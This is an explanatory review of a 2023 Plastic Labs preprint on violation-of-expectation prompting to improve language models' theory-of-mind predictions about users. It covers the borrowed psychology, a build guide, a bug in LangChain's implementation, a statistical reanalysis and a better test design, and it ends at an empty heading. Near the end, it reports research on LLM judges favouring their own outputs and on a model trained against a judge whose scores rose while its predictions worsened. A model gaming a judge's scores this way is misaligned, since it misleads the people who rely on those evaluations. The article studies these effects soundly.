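# The 2023 Plastic Labs paper on violation of expectation and theory of mind in language models

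## What the paper claims and the psychology it borrows

*Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error* (2023) is a preprint by Courtland Leer, Vincent Trost and Vineeth Voruganti about how a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might learn about the person using it. The authors claim that a model predicts its user better if it follows a routine. The model writes a guess about what the user is thinking and will type next, then compares the guess with the message that arrives. It turns any mismatch into short statements about the user, which the software retrieves for later guesses. The routine uses prompts and requires no retraining. The authors tried it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on live conversations with a tutoring chatbot. GPT-4 also graded the predictions, and it rated a larger share of them as good when the routine was running.

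All three authors worked at Plastic Labs, which they described as "a research-driven product company" with the mission of making AI agents act faithfully for the individuals they serve. Its product in 2023 was Bloom, a free AI tutor that people could use on the web or through the chat service Discord. (Anthropic later gave the same name to an unrelated evaluation tool.)

Bloom already relied on guesses about the learner before the experiment. In a post announcing an upgrade, Plastic Labs described a design with two linked calls to a model. After every message from the learner, the first call predicted the learner's unobserved mental state and listed information that would improve the prediction. The software inserted that text into the system prompt, or standing instructions, of the second call, which wrote the reply. An earlier version had used the first call only to reason about what the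 learner needed academically. The company reported that the new Bloom was more pleasant to talk with and less restrictive, though it gave no measurements. The design as described had no step to check whether a prediction was right. The 2023 paper adds that step and stores the results in memory.

### Three borrowed ideas

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute unobservable mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others. If you move the coffee from the cupboard to a drawer without telling your housemate, you can predict that they will look in the cupboard because they still believe the coffee is there.

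Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns mainly from the errors. Leer and colleagues concede that it is not yet a complete theory of how brains work. If you lift a nearly empty milk carton that you think is full, your arm flies up because you had prepared for a heavier one, and you learn from the error to lift it more gently the next time.

A violation of expectation (VoE) is a mismatch between a prediction and what happens. For example, if a friend who has ordered tea at every lunch for years asks for coffee, you pay more attention to the order than usual. In psychology, the phrase also refers to a method of testing infants by measuring how long they look at surprising events. The difference between the two meanings matters for judging the paper.

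To join these ideas, Leer and colleagues draw on a 2013 article by Jorie Koster-Hale and Rebecca Saxe, who found a signature of predictive coding in theory of mind, "reduced activity to predictable stimuli". Leer and colleagues infer that we learn less when other people behave as we predicted, and that our errors improve our picture of them over time. The quoted words describe how strongly the brain responds to a predictable event, so the claim about how much a person learns from it needs separate evidence. If the inference holds, it seems easy to apply to a chatbot, since every incoming message tests the last prediction.

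### Does surprise teach?

Leer and colleagues present VoE as a mechanism for learning, but infant researchers have used it chiefly to measure what infants already expect. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment on infants of five and a half months. The experimenters showed the infants a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest faded. They then placed a box in its path. In one test event the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box. In the other it swung the full 180 degrees, and the infants looked longer at this impossible event. The effect disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path. The experimenters concluded that the infants already expected a hidden box to continue to exist. The procedure could not show whether the infants learned anything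 from the surprise.

The infant study that Leer and colleagues cite, Onishi and Baillargeon's *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005), applied the method to beliefs. It examined whether 15-month-olds could predict an actor's behaviour from her true or false belief about where a toy was hidden, and reported that they could.

That finding has not held up well. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) fully replicated evidence that 2-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance, but their VoE tasks did not reproduce the false-belief result at 18 months, and the infants' looking times fitted no clear prediction. ManyBabies, a large consortium of infant laboratories, studied a related question using a different measure, where people look in anticipation of an action. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the looks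 of 703 adults distinguished between a knowledgeable agent and an ignorant one, but those of 521 toddlers did not. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, reviewed the consortium's first decade and reported that several of its projects had produced null results or even results opposite to the prediction. They add that it is hard to tell whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

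The paper's method depends little on this, since a chatbot's predictions are right or wrong regardless of what infants can do. It depends more on the claim that surprise improves learning, which other experiments address. Margoni and colleagues themselves accept that surprise can lead infants to revise their working model of the world. The developmental psychologists Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015) that 11-month-olds learned more about objects that had just done something impossible.

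Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, then tested the idea on 38 children aged 3 to 6 in a science museum. An experimenter put a toy on a small stage and lowered two cups, covering the toy with one of them. In the ordinary version, she swapped the cups in plain view and lifted them to show the toy in its new place. In the impossible version, she left the cups where they were, used a hidden trapdoor, and lifted them to show the toy under the wrong cup. The final scene looked the same in both versions. She told the child that the cups had "blicked" the toy and asked which of three objects would blick it again. A second trick, in which a green doll seemed to turn into an orange one inside a magician's bag, followed the same design. Each child saw one ordinary event and one impossible one.

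Of the 38 children, 13 chose correctly after the ordinary events, about what guessing among three objects would give, and 26 did after the impossible events. Fourteen children succeeded only after the impossible event and one only after the ordinary event. When Stahl and Feigenson repeated the experiment with 54 children and taught nouns instead of verbs, 30 chose correctly after the impossible events and 20 after the ordinary ones. This smaller difference was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. A further experiment showed that the benefit was limited to the object that had behaved surprisingly.

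Cups and dolls are very different from a chatbot's users. *Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning* comes closest to the paper's social use of the idea. It reports three experiments in which infants of 16 to 19 months watched a person react to an object with the wrong emotion or suddenly reverse a preference. The infants then learned more about the object and, "to some extent", about the person. Leer and colleagues' argument depends on learning about the person, for which the evidence is more tentative.

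The paper cites Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, to support the value of deliberate prediction. In that study, 23 school pupils, aged about 12 on average, learned 90 numerical facts, such as how many out of 10 animal species are insects. For half of the facts, the pupils predicted the number before seeing it. For the other half, they saw the number and then stated what they would have predicted. In a recall test afterwards, pupils' recall of the facts they had seen before stating a guess fell steadily as the distance between the guess and the true number grew. For the facts they had predicted first, recall was U-shaped. It was best when the number matched the prediction or was far from it, and worse in between. A Covid lockdown had cut recruitment short, and the experimenters warned that the sample might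 be too small, but the U-shaped pattern appeared again among 28 university students. It was more pronounced when the students were confident in their predictions.

The study by Brod and colleagues supports only part of what the paper takes from it. Predicting first helped people remember answers that surprised them. But they also remembered confirmed predictions well, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that accurate predictions teach little. A system that takes notes only on its errors keeps no record of what it got right about a person, and the study gives no reason to think such a record is worthless.

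More surprise does not always mean more learning, either. In *Goldilocks pattern of learning after observing unexpected physical events*, Cao, Liu and Feigenson (2025) showed undergraduates objects that violated up to three physical expectations, either one after another or all at once, and taught them a new verb for each event. Learning peaked at two violations and dropped at three. The overall comparison of surprising with ordinary events was not significant in either experiment, so the pattern rests on narrower comparisons. Other students rated their surprise and tried to explain what they had seen. Their surprise rose with every added violation, but their ability to produce explanations rose and then fell, as learning had. Cao and colleagues suspect that people learn from searching for an explanation rather than from the surprise itself. If they are right, Leer and colleagues' analogy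 is a little stronger, because their routine has the model write out why a prediction failed before it stores anything.

People forget, and surprise seems to help them remember by directing their attention to what they would otherwise lose. The routine, by contrast, leaves GPT-4 unchanged, and a database keeps whatever the software writes to it. So the psychology cannot explain why the software would retain facts about a user. It can at most suggest which facts are worth recording, and no study of children or students can settle whether facts drawn from prediction errors serve a chatbot better than facts gathered some other way.

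### Whether language models have a theory of mind

The routine also assumes that a language model can make sensible guesses about mental states, and in 2023 researchers disagreed about that. Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT models passed tests that developmental psychologists give to children, and proposed that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the test stories, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent, made a model fail. Natalie Shapira and colleagues cited Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners, and argued that passing such tests does not necessarily mean the same thing for a model as for a human. Leer and colleagues cited both sides without choosing one, and wrote that the capability is undeniably useful whether or not models "have" theory of mind. That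 is reasonable for their purpose, since a prediction of someone's next message can be right or wrong regardless of how the model produced it.

By 2026 researchers had moved from asking whether models pass theory-of-mind tests to asking what passing shows, and the answers differ by model and task. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o with a story about a man choosing between a nearby box of fruit and a basket fifty steps away. They varied what he believed about the contents and which fruit he liked. GPT-4o's predictions of his choices matched a formal model of human reasoning better than they matched any simpler alternative. The researchers then replaced fruit and distance with film genres and waiting times but kept the logic the same. GPT-4o's predictions in the two stories correlated at only 0.48, and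 its inferences about what the character wanted at 0.18. A person with a general understanding of how beliefs and desires produce actions should apply it to both stories. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

Newer models look stronger when they have to act on their guesses about an opponent. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two strategic games against computer opponents. GPT-5, released in August 2025, earned about as much as people did in a game between an employee tempted to shirk and an employer who may inspect. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. Three other models played the employee game with and without an instruction to predict the opponent's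 move before choosing. The instruction raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. It also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4, but Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, so a better outcome after a written prediction doesn't prove that the prediction was good.

Leer and colleagues' routine requires a model to predict behaviour from a mental state, but a model may describe a user's frustration correctly and still fail to predict what the user types next. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured this gap with short stories and two-answer questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The size of the gap varied widely between tests, and it nearly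 disappeared on one of them. All three models in the study were small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

The most useful result for a builder is that adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama's behaviour predictions, but only to 63.2%. Leer and colleagues had observed in 2023 that when a model reasons and answers in a single call, its answer often doesn't follow its reasoning, especially on theory-of-mind tasks. Their remedy was to feed the written reasoning into a separate call, which is similar to adding the reminder.

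## How to build the prediction loop

Leer and colleagues wrap six steps around each message that a user sends, three before the message arrives and three after it.

| When | Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's message | Predict | The current conversation | A prediction thought: the user's likely mental state, several possible next messages, and a list of missing information |
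| | Search | The list of missing information | The stored user facts closest to it in meaning |
| | Revise | The prediction thought and the retrieved facts | A revised prediction thought |
| After the user's message | Compare | The revised thought and the actual message | A written account of what the prediction got wrong, and why |
| | Derive | That account, the revised thought, the tutor's last message and the user's message | One or more user facts |
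| | Check and store | The new facts | New entries in the database, minus duplicates |

The database is a vector store, which finds texts by similarity of meaning. An OpenAI service turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The software can then use the list of missing information as a search query and retrieve the few closest facts. Leer and colleagues call their retrieval "quite naive". They say only that their check for duplicates is simple, so a builder has to design one. Comparing the wording will catch few duplicates, because a model rarely phrases a fact the same way twice.

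Suppose a student asks Bloom how to open an essay on *Macbeth*. The model might write that the student is nervous about starting and will probably ask for a sample opening, and that it would help to know how the student has reacted to samples before. The search returns a fact from last month, that this student likes to draft alone and then ask for comments. The model changes its prediction to say that the student will paste in a draft. Instead, the student asks whether the thesis has to go in the first paragraph. In the Compare step, the model writes that it predicted a draft but got a question about rules, perhaps because the student doesn't yet know what an opening must contain. In the Derive step, it turns this into a fact, such as "The student wants to know the rules of a form before trying it", and the software stores it.

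That fact is a large conclusion to draw from one question. The procedure tests it only if a later search retrieves it for another prediction. If that prediction fails, the model writes another fact, but Leer and colleagues describe no way to delete or correct the old one.

### Model calls and delay

Predict, Revise, Compare and Derive each take one call to GPT-4, and the tutor's reply takes a fifth. Plastic Labs' *Theory of Mind Is All You Need* describes a design in which Bloom already made the Predict and reply calls, so the violation of expectation procedure adds three calls, plus the database work.

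Predict, Revise and the reply have to run one after another while the student waits, because the stored facts reach the tutor through the revised thought. Compare and Derive can run in the background once the student's message is in, if the next prediction doesn't need the newest fact. Leer and colleagues don't report how many seconds the procedure added, but they think the delay probably helped to cut conversations to about half as many turns, which is a serious drawback for a tutor.

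A builder also has to decide when to predict. If the prediction is meant to shape the tutor's reply, the model has to predict the student's response to a message it hasn't written yet. If the aim is only to collect facts, the software can send the reply first and make the prediction while the student reads. The prediction can then take the actual reply into account without delaying it, but it comes too late to improve that reply.

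### An earlier use of the name

Leer and colleagues use "metacognitive prompting" to mean feeding a model's written "thought" into its next call. They introduce the concept as their own, but Wang and Zhao (2023) had used the name two months earlier for a different method, in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*. Wang and Zhao use a single prompt that tells the model to restate what it has read, make a first judgement, criticise it, settle on an answer with reasons, and rate its own confidence.

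Wang and Zhao tested this on standard language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions about beautiful beaches mean the same thing. Across five models, the average gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting ranged from 2.0% to 4.3%. Their method doesn't predict a user or use memory, and it does all its reasoning in one call, which Leer and colleagues set out to avoid. Leer and colleagues do not cite their paper. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) uses "metacognitive prompting" to mean Wang and Zhao's method, so it is worth checking which method a writer means by the term.

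### What to predict

Plastic Labs first tried to predict the user's next message word for word, but gave that up. In a February 2024 note, *Loose theory of mind imputations are superior to verbatim response predictions*, it reported that exact prediction was very hard and that the results weren't much use. A chatbot lacks the context for it, and even lifelong partners might manage it only a few times a week. It was also unclear what an application should do with a correct prediction.

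Plastic Labs preferred open-ended guesses about the user's mental state for four reasons. A broad guess covers a range of possibilities, so part of it may be useful even if the rest is wrong. It also contains more claims, which give the model more errors to learn from and developers more to inspect when assessing how well the model understands a user. Finally, an application can act on a guess that the user is frustrated, for instance by changing its tone.

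The note offers no measurements, though the small models that Saxena and colleagues tested were indeed often better at naming a mental state than at predicting the resulting behaviour. The reasons also conflict. A fault-tolerant guess is hard to prove wrong, which leaves the model without clear errors to learn from. For example, "The user is curious but may be losing patience" fits almost any reply. The software can't observe the user's mental state, so it can only check its guess against the next message.

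One remedy is to make the model commit to its prediction in advance. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that learns which search strategies work, rather than what users think. Before trying a strategy, the agent records a predicted score, the evidence for it, and an outcome that would challenge its beliefs. A chatbot could similarly record which replies would count against its guess about the user. *CaliMem* also warns that a correct prediction does not validate every claim used to justify it. A student may paste a draft, as predicted, for reasons unrelated to the nervousness the model inferred.

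The 2023 procedure already includes predicting both a mental state and several possible messages. Keeping both seems wise, since the mental state can guide the reply and the software can check the possible messages.

### LangChain's version and its faults

LangChain, which makes a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, turned the paper into ready-made code. LangChain's *Violation of Expectations Chain* demonstrates the code on a ten-message conversation, written by a GPT model, in which a user talks about keeping a journal and an AI suggests building a tool to track emotions. The code processes the conversation once it is over and returns a list of "insights", LangChain's word for facts about the user, which the application has to store itself.

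For each AI message, the code makes four model calls. In the first, the model infers the user's mental state from the chat history, predicts the user's reply, and lists information that would help. The software then searches the store for that information. In the remaining three calls, the model explains how the real reply differed from the prediction, rewrites the prediction to correct those errors, and derives one insight.

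In the paper, the model revises its prediction before the user replies, using stored facts to improve the guess. LangChain moved the revision to after the reply because, it said, a rewritten prediction helps the model produce an insight that doesn't just repeat the user's words. That may be so, but this version can't be used to test the paper's claim. Stored facts now reach the model only after it has made its prediction, so they can't improve it. The code also processes all the replies in parallel, so an insight from the first reply can't inform how the model handles the third.

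LangChain's source code has two smaller problems. It merges the facts it retrieves with the model's list of additional information that would be useful, and labels both as user insights, so items on that list can be mistaken for facts. The model also returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether its prediction was accurate, but the code doesn't use it and derives an insight even when the prediction was accurate.

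The example in LangChain's documentation produced five insights. The last states that the user "may not always respond or engage with prompts". The user had answered every message except the final one, where the example ends. The software had evidently given the model an empty reply, and the model treated it as a trait of the user. The documentation describes one insight for every human message, but the code generates one for every AI message. It never predicts the user's opening message, and it looks for a reply to the final AI message, which has none, so only four of the five insights are based on a real reply. The published source code now stops with an error when a reply is missing, so the example would fail. A leftover instruction to substitute an empty reply suggests that the earlier version did so.

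A more serious fault is that the code gives the model the reply it should be predicting. LangChain's reference documentation describes splitting the conversation into chunks that each end with an AI message, so the first prediction should use two messages, the next four, and so on. To build the chunks, the code adds messages one at a time to a single list and stores that list as a chunk at each AI message. But storing a list this way in JavaScript doesn't copy it, so all five chunks point to the same list. The code finishes adding messages before it makes any predictions, so by then every chunk contains the whole conversation.

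Giving the model the whole conversation when it predicts an earlier user reply can spoil the results in two ways. The model may copy the reply, which makes its prediction look better than it is. Or it may follow its instructions and predict how the user will respond to the AI's most recent message. If that is the tenth message, the software compares a prediction of the eleventh with a much earlier reply. The resulting errors have little to do with how well the model understands the user.

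The printed example appears to have this fault. Its first insight, which belongs to the third message, states that the user "has experience with coding" and has tried journaling. The user mentions journaling in that message, but nobody has mentioned coding by then, and the vector store is empty. The AI first suggests coding in the fourth message, and in the sixth it assumes that the user is comfortable with code, which the user never claims. An assumption the AI made later in the conversation was therefore recorded in an earlier insight as a fact about the user.

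A builder who only reads the output will probably miss this bug, because all five insights sound plausible. Counting the messages in each prediction prompt would expose it, since every count will be 10 instead of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A builder could also put a nonsense word in the user's last message and look for it in the earliest predictions. To fix the bug, the code should store a copy of the list (`[...tempArray]` instead of `tempArray`) and skip any AI message that has no reply.

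### Later systems that learn from prediction errors

The prediction loop is worth building only if it finds better facts than simply asking a model to list what it has learned about the user. Plastic Labs took the simpler route in February 2024, when it released what it called a "naive adaptation" of the paper. The model derived facts from the messages, and the software stored them for later. The description of this version includes no prediction step.

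*What Deserves Memory* (Ma, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Its system, Nemori, divides a conversation into episodes and writes a short cue for each. The model uses the cue and any related facts already stored to guess what happened in the episode. It then compares the guess with the real conversation and extracts whatever the guess missed or got wrong, on the principle that anything the system could have predicted is not worth storing again.

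The Nemori paper tested the system on ten long dialogues, with 1,540 questions about what the speakers had said. A small OpenAI model graded the answers. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the extracted facts alone, facts drawn from prediction errors scored 65.0 out of 100, and facts a model had extracted directly scored 52.0. With GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were 74.9 and 65.5. This is the best evidence so far that the prediction step helps, but the two methods necessarily used different prompts, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Nemori also predicts the content of a finished conversation, and the questions test recall, so a high score doesn't show that a system can predict what a user will think or type next.

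The full Nemori system, which also retrieves summaries of episodes, scored barely higher than giving the model the whole conversation: 73.0 against 72.3 with GPT-4o-mini, and 80.8 against 80.6 with GPT-4.1-mini. It used about an eighth of the text, at least with the smaller model. On a benchmark with conversations more than four times as long, the lead grew to about nine points with both models. But on questions about information that had changed during those conversations, GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5 with Nemori and 78.2 with the full text. To handle such changes, Nemori has a model compare each new fact with similar stored ones and decide whether to add it, merge it or replace what it contradicts. The weak score suggests that this is hard to get right, and Leer and colleagues' procedure has no such step.

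For a builder worried about delay, Nemori's most useful feature may be that it processes episodes instead of single messages. This let it build its memory with about 373 model calls, while four competing systems needed between 921 and 1,602. The calls run after an episode ends, so nobody has to wait for them.

*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the Plastic Labs paper in what it tries to predict. Two language models talked to each other, one of them playing a character with hidden beliefs, desires and intentions. The other, the agent, kept three candidate accounts of that character's mind, each with a level of confidence. It predicted the character's next line from the most likely account, and a separate model scored how similar the real line was to the prediction. The agent then considered what would follow if its account were wrong, wrote an alternative prediction,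 and used the comparison to update its candidates. Leer and colleagues' design stores user facts without confidence levels or competing alternatives, so the database doesn't distinguish a hunch from a well-supported conclusion.

A conversation counted as a success if the language model playing the character judged within ten turns that the other agent had understood it. In conversations that called for empathy, GPT-4 succeeded 55% of the time with the full method, 51% without the counterfactual step, and 43% with no tracking of mental states. In conversations about persuasion, the figures were 55%, 41% and 45%, so tracking mental states without the counterfactual step did slightly worse than not tracking them. Yang and colleagues sampled only 100 dialogues to set up the characters, and the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

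Human annotators also compared the inferred mental states with the ones the researchers had assigned. A builder can't make this comparison with real users, whose actual mental states are unknown. Compared with a simpler tracker, the full method raised GPT-4's precision on beliefs in the empathy conversations from 0.42 to 0.47, but lowered it on intentions from 0.41 to 0.33.

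## How to judge the experiment

Leer and colleagues tested the procedure on people using Bloom's website. Some conversations used a version with VoE, and the rest used a control version that predicted the user's next message from the current conversation alone. After excluding conversations of fewer than three turns, they had 59 conversations with VoE, containing 329 messages, and 55 without it, containing 637. GPT-4 then gave every prediction one of five accuracy ratings, based on the tutor's last message, the prediction thought and the user's actual reply.

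| GPT-4's rating | With VoE | Without VoE |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 35 (10.6%) | 96 (15.1%) |
| Somewhat | 78 (23.7%) | 77 (12.1%) |
| Neutral | 17 (5.2%) | 22 (3.5%) |
| Poorly | 90 (27.4%) | 170 (26.7%) |
| Wrong | 109 (33.1%) | 272 (42.7%) |
| Total | 329 | 637 |

Most predictions were bad in both groups. GPT-4 chose one of the two lowest ratings for 60.5% of predictions with VoE and 69.4% without it. It chose one of the two highest for 34.3% with VoE and 27.2% without it, so VoE produced roughly seven more good predictions per hundred messages. These figures are for a 2023 model, and a current one might do much better with or without VoE.

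### Checking the arithmetic

To test whether chance could explain the gain, Leer and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings and merged the other four into "good" and "bad".

| | With VoE | Without VoE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 113 | 173 | 286 |
| Bad | 199 | 442 | 641 |
| Total | 312 | 615 | 927 |

A chi-square test compares these counts with the counts to expect if VoE made no difference. Overall, 286 of the 927 predictions were good, or 30.9%, so we would expect 96.3 good predictions among the 312 with VoE. There were 113, which is 16.7 more. Because the totals are fixed, the other three counts are also off by 16.7. The formula printed in the paper squares that difference, divides it by each expected count and adds up the results:

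χ² = 16.74²/96.3 + 16.74²/215.7 + 16.74²/189.7 + 16.74²/425.3 ≈ 6.35

The paper reports a chi-square value of 5.97, which is the result with Yates's continuity correction. This correction subtracts 0.5 from each difference between observed and expected counts before squaring it. Common statistical software applies it by default to two-by-two tables, which probably explains why the reported value differs from the printed formula's result. Both values exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. So does the 5.4 that the printed formula gives if we count the neutral ratings as bad instead of dropping them.

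The paper's account of the separate ratings is less reliable. It reports a relative increase of 51% in "somewhat" ratings, but their share rose from 12.1% to 23.7%, or about 96%. The 51% seems to come from dividing the smaller share by the larger, which gives 0.51. The paper's figure for "wrong" ratings, a fall of 22.4%, is correct. It calls the decrease in "very" ratings slight, although their share fell from 15.1% to 10.6%, or about 29%.

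The mistake about "somewhat" understates the result, but it also obscures how much the result depends on that rating, which accounts for all of the gain in good predictions. If only "very" counted as a success, VoE would have done worse than the control, by a margin just short of significance. But if we score the ratings from 1 for "wrong" to 5 for "very", the VoE group still averages higher than the control, at 2.5 against 2.3.

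### Messages from the same conversation

The chi-square test assumes that the messages are independent, but messages from the same student are not. Some students are easier to predict than others throughout a conversation, such as one who answers every question with "ok". Ten messages from one student therefore provide less evidence than one message from each of ten students.

Statisticians express this loss as the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of messages per conversation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between ratings from the same conversation. ρ is 0 if those ratings are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the chi-square value by the design effect gives a rough correction.

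The 927 messages came from 114 conversations, so the average number of messages per conversation, m, is about 8.1. If ρ, the correlation between messages in the same conversation, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7.1 × 0.1 = 1.71. The chi-square value then falls from 6.35 to 3.7, or from 5.97 to 3.5 with Yates's correction, and the result is no longer significant. Because the control conversations were longer, a more careful calculation applies the formula to each group separately. The result then loses significance at a ρ of about 0.09 with Yates's correction and 0.10 without it.

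Leer and colleagues don't discuss this problem or report ρ, so a reader can't tell which side of the threshold the result falls on. A correlation of 0.1 is small and would be unsurprising among messages from one person on one topic. The problem would be worse if conversations varied greatly in length, which increases the design effect, or if some users had several conversations. The paper doesn't give the number of users, so a reader can't rule out the second possibility.

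Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors for model evaluations when the data come in clusters like these. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites Miller as showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. An increase of between 25% and 29% in the standard error would be enough to make the VoE result lose its significance.

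### Other explanations for the better ratings

Even if the difference between the VoE version and the control is real, it may have little to do with what the system had learned about its users. The VoE version had stored facts, but it also had an extra call in which GPT-4 revised its prediction. Revision might improve a prediction even without new information, and the experiment had no control group that revised without the facts.

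Leer and colleagues expected VoE to become more accurate as the database filled up. They could have checked this by testing whether predictions were better for users with many stored facts than for newcomers with none. They report neither this comparison nor the number of facts in the database.

The revised predictions may also have been vaguer. A specific prediction such as "The student will ask for a sample opening" is likely to be either very accurate or wrong, while a judge might well call "The student will want more help with the essay" somewhat accurate. Vaguer predictions would therefore produce more "somewhat" ratings and fewer at both ends of the scale, which is what happened. Leer and colleagues called this "a smoothing effect" and took it as a sign of better predictions. They may be partly right, since the share of "wrong" ratings fell by more than twice as many percentage points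 as the share of "very" ratings. But someone would have to read the predictions to tell how much they improved and how much they just became vaguer.

In the VoE version, the revised thought also shaped the tutor's replies, so the two groups of users were answering different messages. If VoE led the tutor to ask narrower questions, users' answers would have been more predictable, and the ratings could have risen without any improvement in GPT-4's understanding of the user.

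Conversations with VoE were also about half as long, averaging 5.6 messages against 11.6. The control group therefore contributed many more messages from late in a conversation, which may be harder or easier to predict. Excluding conversations with fewer than three turns could also have distorted the comparison. If the delay from VoE drove impatient users away before the third turn, this rule removed them from the VoE group while similar users stayed in the control group.

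A chi-square test already allows for groups of different sizes, so finding a significant difference despite the gap in data size is less noteworthy than Leer and colleagues suggest. The problem is that the two groups may contain different kinds of messages, which more data of the same sort wouldn't fix. The authors also mention that many users asked Bloom to search the internet or do calculations, which it wasn't designed for. These requests add noise, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour one version.

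### GPT-4 as the judge of GPT-4

Leer and colleagues defend using GPT-4 as a judge by saying that language models are "competent arbiters of token similarity". But judging token similarity is simpler than the task they gave GPT-4, which was to decide whether a passage about someone's state of mind, along with several possible next messages, fitted one actual reply. They later call GPT-4's verdict a "naive assessment" and explain that OpenAI's closed models limited how they could measure error.

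Later research suggests that models can be too lenient when they grade their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether answers met yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as containing no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it. In the most extreme case, on tests of computer code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

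Researchers dispute how much of this is real favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model tends to judge badly on questions it can't answer itself. They compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about such questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Even without favouritism, GPT-4's ratings may have been unreliable, because guessing what a person will type next is hard.

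GPT-4 wrote and graded the predictions in both groups, so an equal bias towards its own writing can't explain the gap between them. The bias would have to be stronger for the VoE predictions, which is possible, since they had been through one more round of GPT-4's writing than the control predictions. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied models from six families that revised their own text in response to their own feedback. The text became more fluent without necessarily getting better at the task, and the models tended to favour writing in their own style. Larger models were more resistant to this.

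The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), which trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In one approach, a second copy of the model scored each prediction on whether it matched the meaning and information of the real reply, and training rewarded high scores. The scores rose steadily, but the predictions got worse.

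Gandhi and colleagues could show this because they also measured the probability that the model gave to the words people actually used, reported as an average log-probability, where values closer to zero are better. It started at −3.56 and fell to −4.4 after training with the judge, or to −10.2 when the model also reasoned before answering. Training directly on the real replies raised it to −1.72, and rewarding the model for reasoning that made the real reply more probable raised it to −1.24. Two people then compared 100 predictions from each model with the real replies, without knowing which were real. The judge-trained models won none of the comparisons, and the best model won about half.

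Very long answers could distort the judge's scores, and so could answers that listed several possible replies in parentheses. This matters for the Plastic Labs experiment because its prediction thoughts list several possible replies by design. The researchers also compared a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with human ratings of 50 examples. The correlation was above 0.5 for similarity of meaning but only 0.34 for the speaker's intention, which is nearer to what a prediction thought is meant to capture.

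The parallel is limited because Leer and colleagues never trained GPT-4 to raise its judge's scores, which gave it far less opportunity to learn such tricks. Gandhi and colleagues also found that the tricks worked less well on Claude. Their study proves that a judge's scores can rise while predictions get worse, but not that this happened with Bloom.

### A better test

Most of these problems disappear if every version of the system predicts the same messages. A researcher could take recorded conversations from people who used the tutor several times, build the database from each person's earlier conversations, and have each version predict the replies in a later one. The tutor's messages would then be identical for all versions, and so would the length of the conversations. Five versions would separate the possible causes:

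| Version | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| One prediction, no revision | The starting point |
| Prediction revised without any facts | The effect of a second attempt |
| Prediction revised with another user's facts | The effect of having more text to work with |
| Prediction revised with facts the model listed directly from this user's messages | The effect of knowing the user |
| Prediction revised with facts from VoE | The effect of learning from errors |

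The last two rows matter most to a builder because listing facts directly takes less compute. The Nemori experiments compared these two ways of finding facts, but tested them by answering questions about past conversations instead of predicting new messages.

All versions should produce predictions of the same length with the same number of possible messages, so that none scores better just by making more guesses. People who don't know which version wrote each prediction could grade them. With an open model, the researcher could also measure how probable the real reply becomes once the model has the facts. Leer and colleagues proposed both open models and human labellers in 2023 to improve their own evaluation. The probability measure needs no judge, but it tests only the words of the reply and can't show whether a guess about the user's feelings was right.

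The analysis should treat each user as the independent unit. A builder who can only run a live A/B test like the original would need about 520 independent messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good predictions from 28% to 36%. With eight messages per conversation and a within-conversation correlation (ρ) of 0.1, each group would need roughly 880 messages from 110 conversations, about twice as many conversations as Leer and colleagues had.

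### Plastic Labs' 2025 benchmark

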